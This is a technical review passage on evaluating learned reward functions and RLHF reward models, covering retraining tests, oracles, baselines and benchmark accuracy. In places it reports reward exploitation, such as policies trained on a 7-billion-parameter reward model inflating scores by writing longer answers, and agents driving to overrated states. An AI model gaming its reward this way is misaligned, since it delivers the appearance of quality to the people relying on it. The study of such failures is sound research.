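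The reward is again a weighted sum, θ · φ(o), where φ(o) is the average of the language model's internal numbers for the text. Before seeing any pairs, the method gives each weight in θ a normal distribution that makes values near zero most likely. It models the preference for the detoxified model's text with essentially the formula that Christiano and colleagues used for clips, applied to the rewards of the two texts. Bayes' rule combines the initial distribution with the pairs to give a posterior, which assigns more probability to weights that predict the observed preferences well. A wide posterior means that many different rewards still fit the pairs.

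The exact posterior is too hard to compute, so Bou and colleagues approximate it with a separate normal distribution for each weight. They split the pairs into five batches and use the posterior from each batch as the starting assumption for the next. For the language model Llama-3.2-1B, the posterior narrowed with every batch, which they interpret as the reward becoming less ambiguous.

But the posterior can be narrow even when the reward is wrong, because in this model every informative pair tends to narrow it, even if the assumptions about the agent are false. Treating the weights separately also hides the kind of ambiguity that matters most in IRL. Suppose detoxified texts always contain fewer swear words and fewer exclamation marks, by equal amounts. The data then determine the sum of the two weights but not how to divide it between them. If each weight starts with a variance of 1 and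 the data fix the sum with a precision of 100, the true standard deviation of each weight is about 0.71. Treating the weights separately gives 0.10, which makes both look well established.

The evidence that batches help is also hard to interpret. The paper measures the width of the posterior by the logarithm of the determinant of its covariance matrix, which fell from −196 with one round to −897 with five. Llama-3.2-1B represents text with 2,048 numbers, so the typical weight's standard deviation fell by about 16%. With exact calculations, dividing the same data into batches would make no difference, since Bayes' rule gives the same answer in any order. The narrowing must therefore come from additional data or from the approximation. Accuracy on pairs was almost the same, at 76.0% with one round and 75.2% with five, but this doesn't show whether the two rewards would train equally good policies.

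The paper tests its rewards against two references. Accuracy on pairs measures how often the reward scores the detoxified model's text above the other text in the pair, so the reference is which model wrote each text. The second test scores single texts and compares the scores with the output of the toxicity classifier used to train the model, so it tests more directly whether the reward recovers the training signal. Its main measure, the AUROC, is the probability that the reward scores a random non-toxic text above a random toxic one. It needs no cut-off, and guessing gives 0.5.

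| Model and task | Accuracy on pairs | AUROC on single texts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, toxicity | 75.2% | 0.832 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, toxicity | 77.3% | 0.916 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, helpfulness | 72.5% | 0.70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, helpfulness | 72.9% | 0.70 |

An AUROC of 0.916 is good evidence that the reward separates toxic from non-toxic text much as the classifier does, but it doesn't measure how either one ranks two harmless texts. The weaker results for helpfulness suggest that toxicity is an easy case. Toxicity often depends on a few words. Whether an answer is helpful depends on what the user asked, and this reward has no separate term for the question.

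The paper also claims that the reward's predicted probabilities are well calibrated, so that preferences it predicts with 80% confidence hold about 80% of the time. But the paper's error rate and Brier score for pairs are inconsistent. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. When the reward picks the wrong text, it has given the right one a probability below 0.5, so the squared difference for that pair is at least 0.25. With 24.8% of pairs wrong, the score must be at least 0.062, but the paper reports 0.053. Either the two figures describe different pairs or one calculation differs from the usual definition.

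### What the uncertainty flags

The posterior can also show which texts the reward is uncertain for. Suppose two rewards are equally plausible, and one gives a preference a probability of 90% while the other gives it 10%. Their average is 50%, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, the most possible for a yes-or-no question. Each reward's own prediction has 0.47 bits, so the other 0.53 bits come from the disagreement between the two. Uncertainty from disagreement is called epistemic uncertainty, and more data could reduce it. If both rewards gave 50%, all the uncertainty would come from the text itself.

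Bou and colleagues used the variation among plausible rewards to look for shortcuts, which are irrelevant features that a reward function scores as good behaviour. They inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and measured how much the plausible rewards' scores for the resulting texts varied. They reason that a sound reward should become less certain about such texts, while one that relies on the keywords would become overconfident. The variance distinguished texts whose prompts contained the keywords from those whose prompts did not, with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.88. The AUROC was about 0.63 to 0.70 for the average reward and 0.55 to 0.58, close to chance, for the toxicity classifier's output.

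This is a useful detector of unfamiliar text, but it would miss many shortcuts. With a separate normal distribution for each weight, the variance of a text's reward is

σ₁²φ₁² + σ₂²φ₂² + σ₃²φ₃² + …

where σ₁ is the standard deviation of the first weight and φ₁ is the text's value for the first feature. The researchers rescale the features so that the average training text is at zero. The variance is therefore a kind of squared distance from the average training text. They present its correlation of 0.989 with a standard measure of that distance as confirmation that the method recognises unfamiliar inputs, but the formula almost guarantees a high correlation. The detector would probably flag much the same texts if someone shuffled the preferences before fitting the reward.

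A reward can rely on a shortcut that is common in the training pairs and still have low variance. If the detoxified model often starts with "I think", the reward may learn a large positive weight for that phrase. Thousands of examples would make the weight look certain, so the variance would stay low. To catch this, an auditor could add or remove the phrase without changing the rest of the text, then check whether the reward changes.

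### Which model made this?

As in the maze experiments, a reward can be good at telling two sources apart without measuring what it is supposed to measure. If 20% of the original model's texts are toxic and none of the detoxified model's are, a perfect toxicity detector picks the detoxified model's text from a pair with 60% accuracy. It gets the 20% of pairs that contain a toxic text right, and half of the rest by chance. More generally, its accuracy is 50% plus half the difference between the two models' rates of toxicity.

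In *The Alignment Auditor*, the original models wrote toxic continuations for about 12% to 26% of a set of high-risk prompts, and most of the detoxified models ended at 2% or less. If the test pairs were similar, a perfect yes-or-no toxicity detector could reach at most 63% accuracy. The extracted reward reached 75.2%, so in that case it must also have depended on something other than whether a continuation was toxic. It may have depended on finer degrees of toxicity, which the classifier's scores also reflect, or on differences in style unrelated to toxicity.

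The same problem is more serious in an experiment with image generators. Nuti and colleagues extracted a reward by comparing two diffusion models, Stable Diffusion and Safe Stable Diffusion, which uses the same network but steers each image away from a list of undesirable content. They used prompts designed to elicit unsafe images from the ordinary version. The extracted reward separated the two versions' images with over 90% accuracy on a held-out set with equal numbers from each.

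That accuracy measures how well the reward identifies which version made an image, not whether the image is harmful. A perfect harm detector would reach 90% only if the two versions' rates of harmful images differed by 80 percentage points, for example 85% for the ordinary version and 5% for the safe one. The paper doesn't report these rates. If the gap was smaller, the reward must have relied partly on other traces of the steering, which can change an image's composition or colours even when nothing in it was harmful.

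The evidence about harm comes from examples. Nuti and colleagues took batches of held-out images and decoded the ones with the highest and lowest reward in each. The high-reward images were safe, while the low-reward ones typically contained disturbing or hateful material. The paper shows three of each. This suggests that the reward is related to harmfulness at the extremes, but the examples don't provide an error rate, and most images fall between those extremes.

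A stronger test would be to have people label a few hundred images as harmful or harmless, then compare the reward with their labels separately for each version. Every image in a comparison would then come from the same version, so if the reward still ranked harmless images above harmful ones, differences between the versions could not explain it.

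## Training a new policy on the learned reward

Most people who learn a reward intend to train an agent on it. The retraining test does this and then examines how the agent behaves. Gleave and colleagues call it the rollout method and trace it back to the earliest work on IRL. It has five steps:

1. Freeze the learned reward.
2. Create a new policy with random settings.
3. Train the policy by reinforcement learning, using only the learned reward.
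4. Score the finished policy with the true reward. If nobody knows the true reward, people or some other judge have to assess the behaviour instead.
5. Repeat with different random seeds, because two training runs on the same reward can end very differently.

### How a good reward can fail and a bad one can pass

The final score depends on the training algorithm as well as the reward. Suppose the maze robot trains on its ground-truth reward but never happens to turn left at the junction. It learns to go to the socket and earns 4.5 when it could have earned 9. An evaluator may wrongly blame the reward, an error that Gleave and colleagues call a false negative.

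Scoring the expert's demonstrations with the learned reward as well can reveal a false negative. Here the expert's run earns 9, more than the trained policy, so the algorithm failed to find a better policy and the result is weak evidence about the reward. If the trained policy instead earns more learned reward than the expert but behaves worse, the algorithm worked and the reward is wrong.

False positives are harder to notice. The swapped reward passes because every robot trained well on it goes to the dock, and its error shows only if the dock closes.

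Retraining is good at finding places that the reward overrates, such as the one in Mirage, because the policy learns to reach them. It often misses errors among the options that the policy doesn't choose. A reward may also pass with a weak training algorithm but fail with a stronger one that finds an overrated place the weak one missed.

### Why the policy has to be new

Many reward-learning methods train a policy at the same time as the reward. Scoring that policy instead of training a new one can make a bad reward look good. In PointMaze, the policies that Gleave and colleagues trained alongside the two adversarial IRL rewards had returns of −5.43 and −5.05, about as good as policies trained on the true reward, but new policies trained on the same two rewards had returns of −27.3 and −30.7.

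A policy trained alongside a reward learns from a series of rewards, because the reward is updated as the policy improves. Early versions have to guide a poor policy towards the goal, while later ones only have to correct small faults in a good policy. The researcher keeps the last version, which may no longer help train a new policy. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the adversarial rewards were reasonable on transitions made by the policies trained with them, but not on those made by a policy starting from scratch.

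McKinney, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, found the same problem in learning from preferences. In each round of the method they studied, a policy called the sampler produces clips, a labeller compares them, and the reward and the sampler are both trained further. The labeller was a program whose choices followed the true reward, with some noise.

On HalfCheetah, the researchers varied the sampler's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps while keeping the number of comparisons the same. For each amount, they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each reward. More sampler training produced better samplers but worse new policies, so anyone who judged the rewards by their samplers would have chosen the wrong amount of training.

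In an example with 8 million steps, the clips clustered at high levels of true reward, while with 1 million they covered the range more evenly. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the reward overfitted to good running and so gave poor guidance to a policy that couldn't run yet. They found no significant effect of this kind in their small grid tasks, so it may depend on the environment.

One of those grid tasks shows another cause of failure. The grid has two rooms joined by a doorway, and the agent earns reward for staying in the inside room. The samplers mostly stayed there, so the labeller saw few clips from the outside room, and the learned reward for that room was largely arbitrary. Some of the new policies did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse and earned almost no reward. The researchers attribute such failures to places outside the data where the learned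 reward was higher than anywhere in the data.

Averaging five separately trained rewards removed these failures. In all 20 runs, the new policy did at least as well as its sampler, although the samplers hardly changed. Averaging can't remove an error that all five rewards share, but if their errors are independent and similar in size, it reduces the typical error to about 45% (1/√5) of its original size, so very high values become rarer.

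McKinney and colleagues accept that someone who only wants a policy for one environment can keep the sampler and discard the reward. They argue that such a method has learned a policy, so calling it reward learning is inaccurate.

### Changing the environment before retraining

Fu and colleagues made the test harder by changing the environment before training the new policy. Gleave and colleagues based their PointMaze experiment on this transfer test. They moved the wall so that a policy trained in the original maze would run into it.

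The two adversarial rewards had already failed in the original maze, so testing them with the wall moved added little information. A transfer test is most informative for a reward that has passed in the original environment.

Training a new policy reveals different errors depending on how the environment is changed. In the five-square maze, crossing the side corridors exposes the action-bound reward but not the swapped one, if the swapped reward's values are tied to the destinations. Closing the dock exposes the swapped reward, but the action-bound reward correctly sends the robot to the socket. An evaluator therefore needs to try the kinds of change the agent is likely to meet.

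### Small average error, large regret

A reward that fits its training data closely on average can still produce a terrible policy. Developers usually know how close the fit is already, but checking the policy requires retraining, which takes a lot of compute.

For example, suppose a warehouse robot can earn up to 1 per step and has a discount factor of 0.99, so its best possible return is 100. The learned reward is right except in one corner near the start, where it is 10 per step and the true reward is 0. Only one in 10,000 recorded steps was in that corner, so the average error is 10/10,000, or 0.001. A robot trained on this reward drives to the corner and stays there. Its true return is close to 0 and its regret is close to 100, the largest possible.

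A stricter limit on the average error doesn't solve the problem. If the corner accounts for one recorded step in a million, the average error falls to 0.00001 but the regret stays the same. For any permitted error above zero, there is some set of training data for which a reward within the limit leads to almost the maximum regret.

The guarantee returns under much the same coverage condition as in the regret bound for EPIC. Neither the best policy under the true reward nor the best policy under the learned one may take any step more than K times as often as it appears in the data, with later steps counting for less because of discounting. If the average error on the data is ε, the learned reward misjudges each policy's return by at most Kε/(1 − γ). In the worst case, it underrates the truly best policy by this amount and overrates the other by the same amount, so

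regret ≤ 2Kε/(1 − γ)

In the warehouse, K is about 10,000 and the bound is 2,000, which is too large to be useful. Guaranteeing a regret of at most 10 would require an average error below 0.000005. The error in the corner would then be at most 0.05, which is too small to make the robot leave a place worth 1 per step.

Developers can lower K by collecting broader data or by keeping the policy close to the data. Language model training often includes a penalty, of strength λ, for drifting from the initial model. With this penalty, the best policy multiplies each answer's initial probability by exp(reward/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

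Suppose the initial model gives a certain bad answer once in 10,000 times, and the reward overrates that answer by 10 relative to all the others. The trained model then gives it 69% of the time with a penalty weight of λ = 1, but only 1.5% of the time with λ = 2. Protecting against a larger error requires a stronger penalty.

### Retraining with language models

In work on language models, people usually call the learned reward a reward model. Its standard score is accuracy on labelled pairs of answers.

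Measuring a reward model's accuracy takes much less compute than training a policy on it. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) took about eight minutes to test a typical 8-billion-parameter reward model on their benchmark, but each of their training runs took two days on 16 GPUs. It would save a lot of money if accuracy predicted how good the trained policy would be.

Researchers need some way to score the policies trained on a learned reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labels pairs of answers, a second reward model learns from those labels, and the gold model then scores a policy trained on the second model. The true reward in this retraining test is known, but a high score shows only that the policy scores well under the gold model, which may have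 faults of its own.

Unlike the policy in PointMaze, the policy in these experiments is usually a competent language model before training starts. The experiments may therefore miss rewards that would guide an untrained policy poorly.

### A perfectly accurate reward that trains slowly

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, deliberately produced a false negative. They used ArmoRM, an existing high-quality reward model, as the gold model and trained five reward models on its labels. They made a sixth by shrinking the differences between ArmoRM's scores while keeping their order. The sixth ranked all pairs of the policy's own answers correctly, while the other five ranked 59% to 66% correctly. Yet the gold score rose much more slowly when a policy trained on the sixth model than when it trained on less accurate ones.

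The explanation lies in how training changes a policy. In a simple model where each answer has its own adjustable score, the push on an answer is

probability of the answer × (its reward − the average reward)

Suppose a policy gives two answers equally often. If their rewards are 1 and 0, the pushes are 0.25 and −0.25. If the rewards are 0.501 and 0.499, the order is the same but the pushes are 500 times weaker. Multiplying the second pair of rewards by 500 would remove this difference, so Razin and colleagues first put all the rewards on a common scale. The sixth model still had the lowest variance on the answers the policy was likely to give. Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to variance^(−1/3), so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 multiplies this minimum time by ten.

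After one pass through the training prompts, the rise in gold score had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. These figures come from only six reward models, including one that was built to have perfect accuracy and low variance. Razin and colleagues note that accuracy isn't always negatively correlated with improvement. They also found that the best of four public reward models depended on the language model being trained, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every policy.

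### Errors that help

Some errors in a reward can speed up learning. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses a policy that chooses among one excellent answer worth 1, one mediocre answer worth 0.8, and many bad ones worth −1. Suppose the policy starts by giving the excellent answer 0.1% of the time and the mediocre one 10% of the time, so the average reward is about −0.82. The push towards an answer is its probability multiplied by how far its reward exceeds the average, which is 0.162 for the mediocre answer and 0.0018 for the excellent one. The policy therefore learns to give the mediocre answer and can stay stuck on it for a very long time. If the reward wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the policy moves directly towards the excellent one.

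The same thing can happen with partial credit. Shang and colleagues trained a small language model to follow two instructions at once, one of which might be to start its response with a verb. When one instruction was much easier for the model at the start, giving half credit for each sometimes taught it only the easier one, while giving credit only for following both taught it both. When the two were about equally easy, both schemes tended to work.

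Accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally. Shang and colleagues tried a version that ignores a wrong ranking if the reward model scores every worse answer below the policy's current average, since training will generally make those answers less likely. They compared it with ordinary accuracy by training four language models on 13 reward models each, with ArmoRM as the gold model. The adjusted version usually predicted improvement better, but its correlation with the rise in gold score was below 0.4, and some of the correlations they measured were negative.

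### How far label accuracy predicts the result

Very inaccurate reward models produce bad policies. Malik and colleagues started with a language model whose average benchmark score was 54.1. They trained it with each of 17 reward models and recorded its best score after training. On most of their accuracy test, a reward model has to pick the best of four answers, so guessing gets about 25%.

| Reward models | Score on *RewardBench 2* | Policy's score after training |
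|---|---|---|
| Nine from the policy's own model family, with matching prompts | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Three poor ones from the same family | 6.1 to 42.0 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Two from the same family, trained on different prompts | 65.6 to 66.7 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Three built from a different model | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

Accuracy separates the three poor reward models from the nine good ones, but it does not help to choose among the nine. The best policy came from the reward model with the second-lowest accuracy of the nine. The three most accurate reward models produced policies little better than the starting policy, which Malik and colleagues attribute to a mismatch between the reward model and the policy.

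The same benchmark was much better at predicting results for best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. Across 113 reward models choosing from 16 answers, the correlation between accuracy and the quality of the chosen answers was 0.87. Training has no built-in limit on how much more common an answer can become, but choosing from 16 can make it at most 16 times as common. A bad answer that appears once in 10,000 answers can therefore rise to at most 0.16%, however much the reward overrates it.

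Two reward models with nearly equal accuracy can also lead to opposite results. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, two language models that explain their reasoning before choosing the better answer. Their accuracies differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. A policy trained with Qwen3-14B as the judge kept improving, but one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. The learned reward rose steadily in both cases.

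Lai and colleagues then checked the judges' reasons. On one benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices and 40% of Qwen3-14B's came with reasons that didn't match a reference explanation, such as praising bullet points when the real difference was empathy. A score that requires both the right choice and matching reasons correlated with the quality of the trained policy at 0.92 to 0.96, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for accuracy alone.

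Those correlations rest on about seven reward models, and the collapsed policy strongly affects them. Recalculating them without RRM-32B, from the published scores of the other six, gives 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter score. Accuracy therefore predicted ordinary differences fairly well but did not predict the collapse, which a developer would most want to foresee. The stricter score also relies heavily on another language model, Gemini-3-Pro, which wrote the reference explanations and judged whether the reasons matched.

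How well a reward model's score predicts the quality of the trained policy also depends on the benchmark. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were correlated with worse trained policies. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies on 17 reward models and found that accuracy on a multilingual version of RewardBench explained less than 10% of the variation in policy quality, while accuracy on the paper's own benchmark, CARE, explained more than 60%. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) also reports that its own benchmark predicts policy quality better than others do. Benchmark designers benefit from such results, so tests by other groups on new policies would be stronger evidence.

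A benchmark that predicts well on average can still miss a flaw that training then exploits. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes the training of a family of reasoning models, compared reward models of different sizes. Policies trained on a reward model with 7 billion parameters tended to raise their reward by writing longer answers, while answer lengths stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model. The paper concludes that vulnerability to this kind of exploitation matters more than the RewardBench score. A developer can check whether answers get longer as the reward rises, but only after starting to train a policy.

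## Comparing the result with an oracle and with a wrong reward

Suppose a policy trained on a learned reward earns 76 points. That may be close to the highest possible score, or no better than the policy would have earned with a constant reward. To interpret the score, we need an oracle as the upper reference point and a wrong-reward baseline as the lower one.

### Kinds of oracle

Researchers use several kinds of oracle, and the gap to each measures something different.

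| Oracle | Extra information it has | What the gap includes |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on the true reward with the same algorithm | The true reward | The cost of replacing the true reward with the learned one |
| The expert's own return | The expert's skill | That cost, plus any failure of the training algorithm to match the expert |
| Exactly optimal policy, in small environments | The true reward and the dynamics | All the return lost, for any reason |
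| Classifier trained on the true labels | The labels | What extraction loses compared with learning the labels directly |
| Labeller that answers from the true reward | Error-free comparisons | The cost of mistakes and inconsistency in people's answers |

The policy trained on the true reward is usually the most informative oracle for judging a learned reward, because only the reward differs between the two training runs. In a comparison with the expert, the learner differs too.

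A classifier trained directly on labels is the right oracle when the test is agreement with labels. For example, suppose an extracted reward agrees with 85% of the labels on a balanced set. If a classifier using the same kind of function reaches only 90%, the features limit both, and extraction has lost little.

### The normalised score

A simple way to combine the comparisons is

normalised score = (learned − floor) / (oracle − floor)

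All three terms are averages of the true return, or of whatever measure the test uses. The score is 1 if the result matches the oracle and 0 if it matches the floor.

The choice of floor can change the conclusion. If the oracle earns 100, a policy trained on the learned reward earns 74, and a random policy earns 0, the normalised score is 74%. But if a policy trained on a constant reward already earns 60, the score against that floor is (74 − 60)/(100 − 60), or 35%, which means the learned reward has supplied about a third of what a reward could add.

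Dividing the learned reward's score by the oracle's score, without subtracting a floor from both, works only if zero is a sensible floor. In the PointMaze experiment by Gleave and colleagues, agents in the test maze averaged returns of −5.04 when trained on the preference reward and −6.59 when trained on the true reward. The preference reward did better, but the ratio of 76% makes it look worse.

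The gap between the oracle and the learned reward mixes several errors. Let M be the best possible return, and B the true return of the best policy for the learned reward. Then

oracle − learned = (M − B) + (B − learned) − (M − oracle)

M − B is the regret that the learned reward causes. B − learned is the return lost because training on the learned reward is imperfect, and M − oracle is the same loss for training on the true reward. If M = 100, B = 90, the oracle scores 85 and the learned score is 70, the gap between the oracle and the learned score is 10 + 20 − 15 = 15. Imperfect training accounts for 20 of the 30 points between M and the learned score. Reading the 15-point gap as reward error would overstate that error by half, since the learned reward causes only 10 points of regret.

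B − learned can also be negative, if training never finds a place that the learned reward overrates. The gap is then too small.

Random seeds also add noise. If individual runs have a standard deviation of 20 and each average covers five runs, the standard error of the difference is about 12.6, so a gap of 15 could easily be chance. Retraining the policy on one learned reward measures only part of the noise, because learning the reward again from new data may give a different reward. McKinney and colleagues learned several rewards and trained several policies on each, which separates the two sources of noise.

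### Three-quarters of the oracle in Maze2D

Nuti and colleagues extracted relative rewards by comparing two diffusion models. They then used PPO, a standard trial-and-error algorithm, to train new agents in each maze on either the true reward or the extracted one. The policy trained on the true reward served as the oracle.

| Maze | True reward | Extracted reward | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 92.89 ± 11.79 | 76.45 ± 19.10 | 82% |
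| U-shaped | 94.94 ± 8.89 | 74.52 ± 18.32 | 78% |
| Medium | 423.21 ± 51.30 | 276.10 ± 65.21 | 65% |
| Large | 388.76 ± 121.39 | 267.56 ± 98.45 | 69% |

The average ratio is about 74%. The paper presents this as evidence that the extracted reward is robust, and it does show that most of the rewards could guide an agent trained from scratch, which a correct peak on a map cannot show. But the average weights all four mazes equally. The ratio is about 80% in the two simple mazes and about 67% in the two advanced ones, even though the rewards peaked at the right goal equally often in both groups.

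The table does not define the figures after ±, and how sure we can be of the gaps depends on what they mean. If they are standard errors, none of the four gaps reaches two standard errors of the difference, although all four are in the same direction. If they are standard deviations over 40 runs (eight goals with five seeds each), every gap is more than four standard errors.

If the spreads in the table are standard deviations, partial success was more common than complete failure. The 74% could mean that every agent earned about three-quarters of the oracle's score, or that three in four matched the oracle while the rest went to the wrong place and earned nothing. The second pattern would fit the finding that 78% of the rewards peaked at the goal, but in the open maze it would produce a standard deviation between runs of about 35, and the spread in the table is 19.

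The oracle is least certain in the large maze, where its spread of 121 suggests that PPO often did poorly even with the correct reward. If a return of about 510, one spread above the average, is achievable, then agents trained on the extracted reward earned at most 52% of the best possible return.

Nuti and colleagues mention that a random policy scores close to zero, so the ratios are approximately normalised scores, with a random policy at zero. They don't report a result for a constant reward, but that probably matters little in this experiment. If every run lasts equally long, a constant reward gives a PPO agent no reason to prefer one action to another, so the agent should do about as badly as a random policy.

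A more demanding baseline would be to train each agent on the reward extracted for a different goal in the same maze. That agent would still learn to get around the walls and settle somewhere, and in a small maze it might sometimes settle near the right goal. The rewards for this baseline already exist, since each maze has eight goals.

### Steering without a true-reward row

The same paper tests extracted rewards on three simulated robots that have to move forward as fast as possible. Here the researchers steered existing diffusion models instead of training new policies. They added a multiple of the reward's gradient to each denoising step, which nudges the generated plan towards higher reward. They extracted the reward by comparing a weak base model with an expert model, then used it to steer both the weak model and a medium-quality model that had played no part in learning the reward.

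| Model and robot | Unsteered | Discriminator | Extracted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, HalfCheetah | 30.38 | 30.41 | 31.65 |
| Weak, Hopper | 24.67 | 25.12 | 27.04 |
| Weak, Walker2d | 28.20 | 27.98 | 38.40 |
| Medium, HalfCheetah | 59.41 | 70.79 | 69.32 |
| Medium, Hopper | 58.80 | 59.42 | 64.97 |
| Medium, Walker2d | 96.12 | 96.75 | 102.05 |

The unsteered model is the lower baseline. The discriminator is a network of the same design as the reward, trained to tell whether a trajectory came from the base data or the expert data. It has no information about the true reward, so it is a rival method rather than an oracle. With unlimited data, its log odds would equal the log ratio that the extracted reward estimates. The comparison therefore tests two ways of estimating the same quantity, and gradient matching did better in five of the six rows. On the medium HalfCheetah model, the discriminator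 scored 1.47 points higher, with spreads of 1.92 and 0.80, so that row is close to a tie.

The table doesn't include a model steered by the true reward, so we cannot tell whether the gain of 10.2 points for the weak Walker2d model is large. The extracted reward delivered 86% of the possible gain if true-reward steering would have brought the score to 40, but only 20% if it would have reached 80. The weak HalfCheetah model gained only 1.27 points, which may be because the extracted reward is poor or because the model rarely generates anything better for a reward to select.

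The paper describes the Walker2d gain as a 36% improvement, which is correct relative to the unsteered score. A row for the expert model would have shown how much of the gap between the weak model and the expert this gain closes. If these are the benchmark's usual normalised scores, in which an expert gets about 100, it closes roughly 14% of that gap.

Steering also has settings that serve the same role as the training algorithm, such as how strongly to apply the gradient and when to stop applying it. When Nuti and colleagues varied these settings, steered Hopper scores ranged from 19.65 to 25.03, though they call the results stable. Unsteered Hopper models scored 24.67 in the main comparison and 22.95 in a repeat with new base models, so steering with the wrong settings was worse than not steering. Steering with the true reward would therefore need its own tuning to be a fair oracle.

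### When a learned reward beats the oracle

An oracle trained on the true reward shows only what that reward can achieve with one algorithm and one training budget, so a learned reward can beat it. The shaped reward from the five-square maze does so when the algorithm looks only one step ahead and waits if moving brings no gain. Under the true reward, stepping forward to the junction gives a reward of 0, so the robot stays at the start and gets a return of 0. Under the shaped reward, the same step gives a reward of 9, and the robot goes on to the dock for a true return of 9. This is the best possible return, so the learned reward has no regret, while the oracle falls 9 short.

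In 2017, Christiano and colleagues found that on simulated robot tasks, a reward learned from 1,400 synthetic comparisons led to slightly better policies than the true reward. They suggested that the learned reward was better shaped because it rewarded behaviour that usually comes before high reward. In the racing game Enduro, an agent exploring at random rarely overtakes another car. People gave credit for any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their choices outscored one trained on the game's own points.

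PointMaze may be another case. In the test maze, agents trained on the preference reward scored 1.55 points higher than agents trained on the true reward. With nine agents per reward, that difference exceeds two standard errors only if individual agents' returns have a standard deviation below about 1.6. In the original maze, agents trained on the true reward scored higher. If the advantage in the test maze is real, agents trained on the true reward fell at least 1.55 points short of the best possible return there. It would not show that the preference reward describes the goal better, because the true reward defines the goal.

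Trained oracles can be much worse than this. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) learned rewards from a few comparisons between recorded clips. They then used offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on recorded data without letting it act in the environment. They scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and a policy trained on the true reward gets 100. Of the 80 scores they report for learned rewards, 24 are above 100.

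The highest score, 176.4, is for HalfCheetah with recordings of an expert. On the original scale, the oracle in that task earned 467.8 and the policy trained on the learned reward earned about 1,044. With recordings of mixed quality, the same algorithm trained on the true reward produced a policy that earned 4,138 on the same robot. The policy that scored 176.4 is therefore still poor, because the oracle's result, supposedly an upper limit, was only about a ninth of 4,138.

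Chance explains some of the other cases. Each score averages only three seeds and has no interval, and the table compares five ways of choosing comparisons, so there are five opportunities per task to exceed the oracle by luck. The score in the simulated kitchen was 158.8, and Shin and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was better shaped than the true one. But training on the true reward gave a return of only 0.3 in that task, so a small absolute difference makes a large percentage. Training on a reward of zero gave the same return to the printed precision.

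A reward can also beat a classifier used as its oracle, as one of the toxicity rewards did on human labels.

Scoring the oracle's policy with the learned reward can show that training on that reward fell short, just as scoring expert demonstrations can in the retraining test. If the oracle scores below the policy trained on the learned reward, training the oracle for longer or with another algorithm shows whether the gap lasts. If the gap disappears, the learned reward only made learning faster.

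### Good policies from wrong rewards

The score from a wrong reward can be surprisingly high when training uses recorded data. Before testing their own method, Shin and colleagues replaced the true rewards in 17 standard tasks with zeros or with the data set's average reward. Some of their results are below.

| Task and recorded data | True reward | Constant | Zero | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
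| Maze2D, U-shaped | 104.4 | 56.5 | 55.0 | 49.5 |
| Maze2D, medium | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 |
| HalfCheetah, mixed quality | 4,138.2 | 3,934.7 | 3,830.2 | −285.8 |
| HalfCheetah, medium quality | 4,096.0 | 3,984.4 | 3,898.3 | −285.8 |
| Hopper, medium quality | 1,152.1 | 1,192.8 | 963.6 | 18.3 |
| Hopper, expert | 571.7 | 617.2 | 427.6 | 18.3 |

In both Hopper tasks shown, a constant reward did better than the true one. In the HalfCheetah tasks, it made up more than 95% of the difference in score between a random policy and the oracle. Shin and colleagues show that their training algorithm copies the recorded behaviour when every reward is zero, so the score reflects the quality of the recordings. The mazes are different because their recordings contain trips to many destinations. Copying them takes the ball all over the maze, so the policy needs a reward to learn where to stop.

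A random policy is a misleading floor in such tasks. On the mixed-quality HalfCheetah data, one way of choosing comparisons produced a learned reward that scored 96.2 out of 100. A constant reward, which carries no information, would have scored 95.4. If the constant reward's score is used as the floor instead, 96.2 becomes 17%. Another learned reward scored 94.0, which is worse than the constant reward.

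Shin and colleagues therefore kept only the tasks where the best trivial result left at least 20% of the range for a reward to improve on. Five of the 17 tasks passed. One was a kitchen task with a reported figure of 25%, which the printed scores are too coarse to confirm. Another kitchen task has a reported figure of 16.7%, but its constant reward did better than its true reward, so the correct figure would be zero. These problems make the kitchen results less trustworthy than the maze results.

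The tasks they kept give much clearer evidence. Six people compared clips to teach an agent a goal in the medium maze, and the best version of the method scored 122.6, against 134.6 with the true reward. The highest floor score in that maze was 44.8, from a random policy, so learning from the people's comparisons achieved about 87% of the true reward's improvement over that floor.

### The survival instinct

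Wrong rewards sometimes produce policies that are better than the recorded behaviour, which copying alone cannot explain. To find out why, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They replaced the true reward with zero, random numbers between 0 and 1, or its negative.

Their explanation begins with the pessimism of many offline algorithms, which assume the worst about situations missing from the data because they cannot try an action to see what happens. This gives the agent an incentive to stay in situations the data covers, whatever the reward.

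A two-choice example shows how that can amount to good behaviour. A robot earns 1 for each hop forward. The recordings contain many hops, and each recording stops when the robot falls. A pessimistic algorithm values every step after a fall at −2, which is worse than any reward in the data. With a discount factor of 0.99, the estimated returns are:

| Reward used in training | Keep hopping | Fall now |
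|---|---|---|
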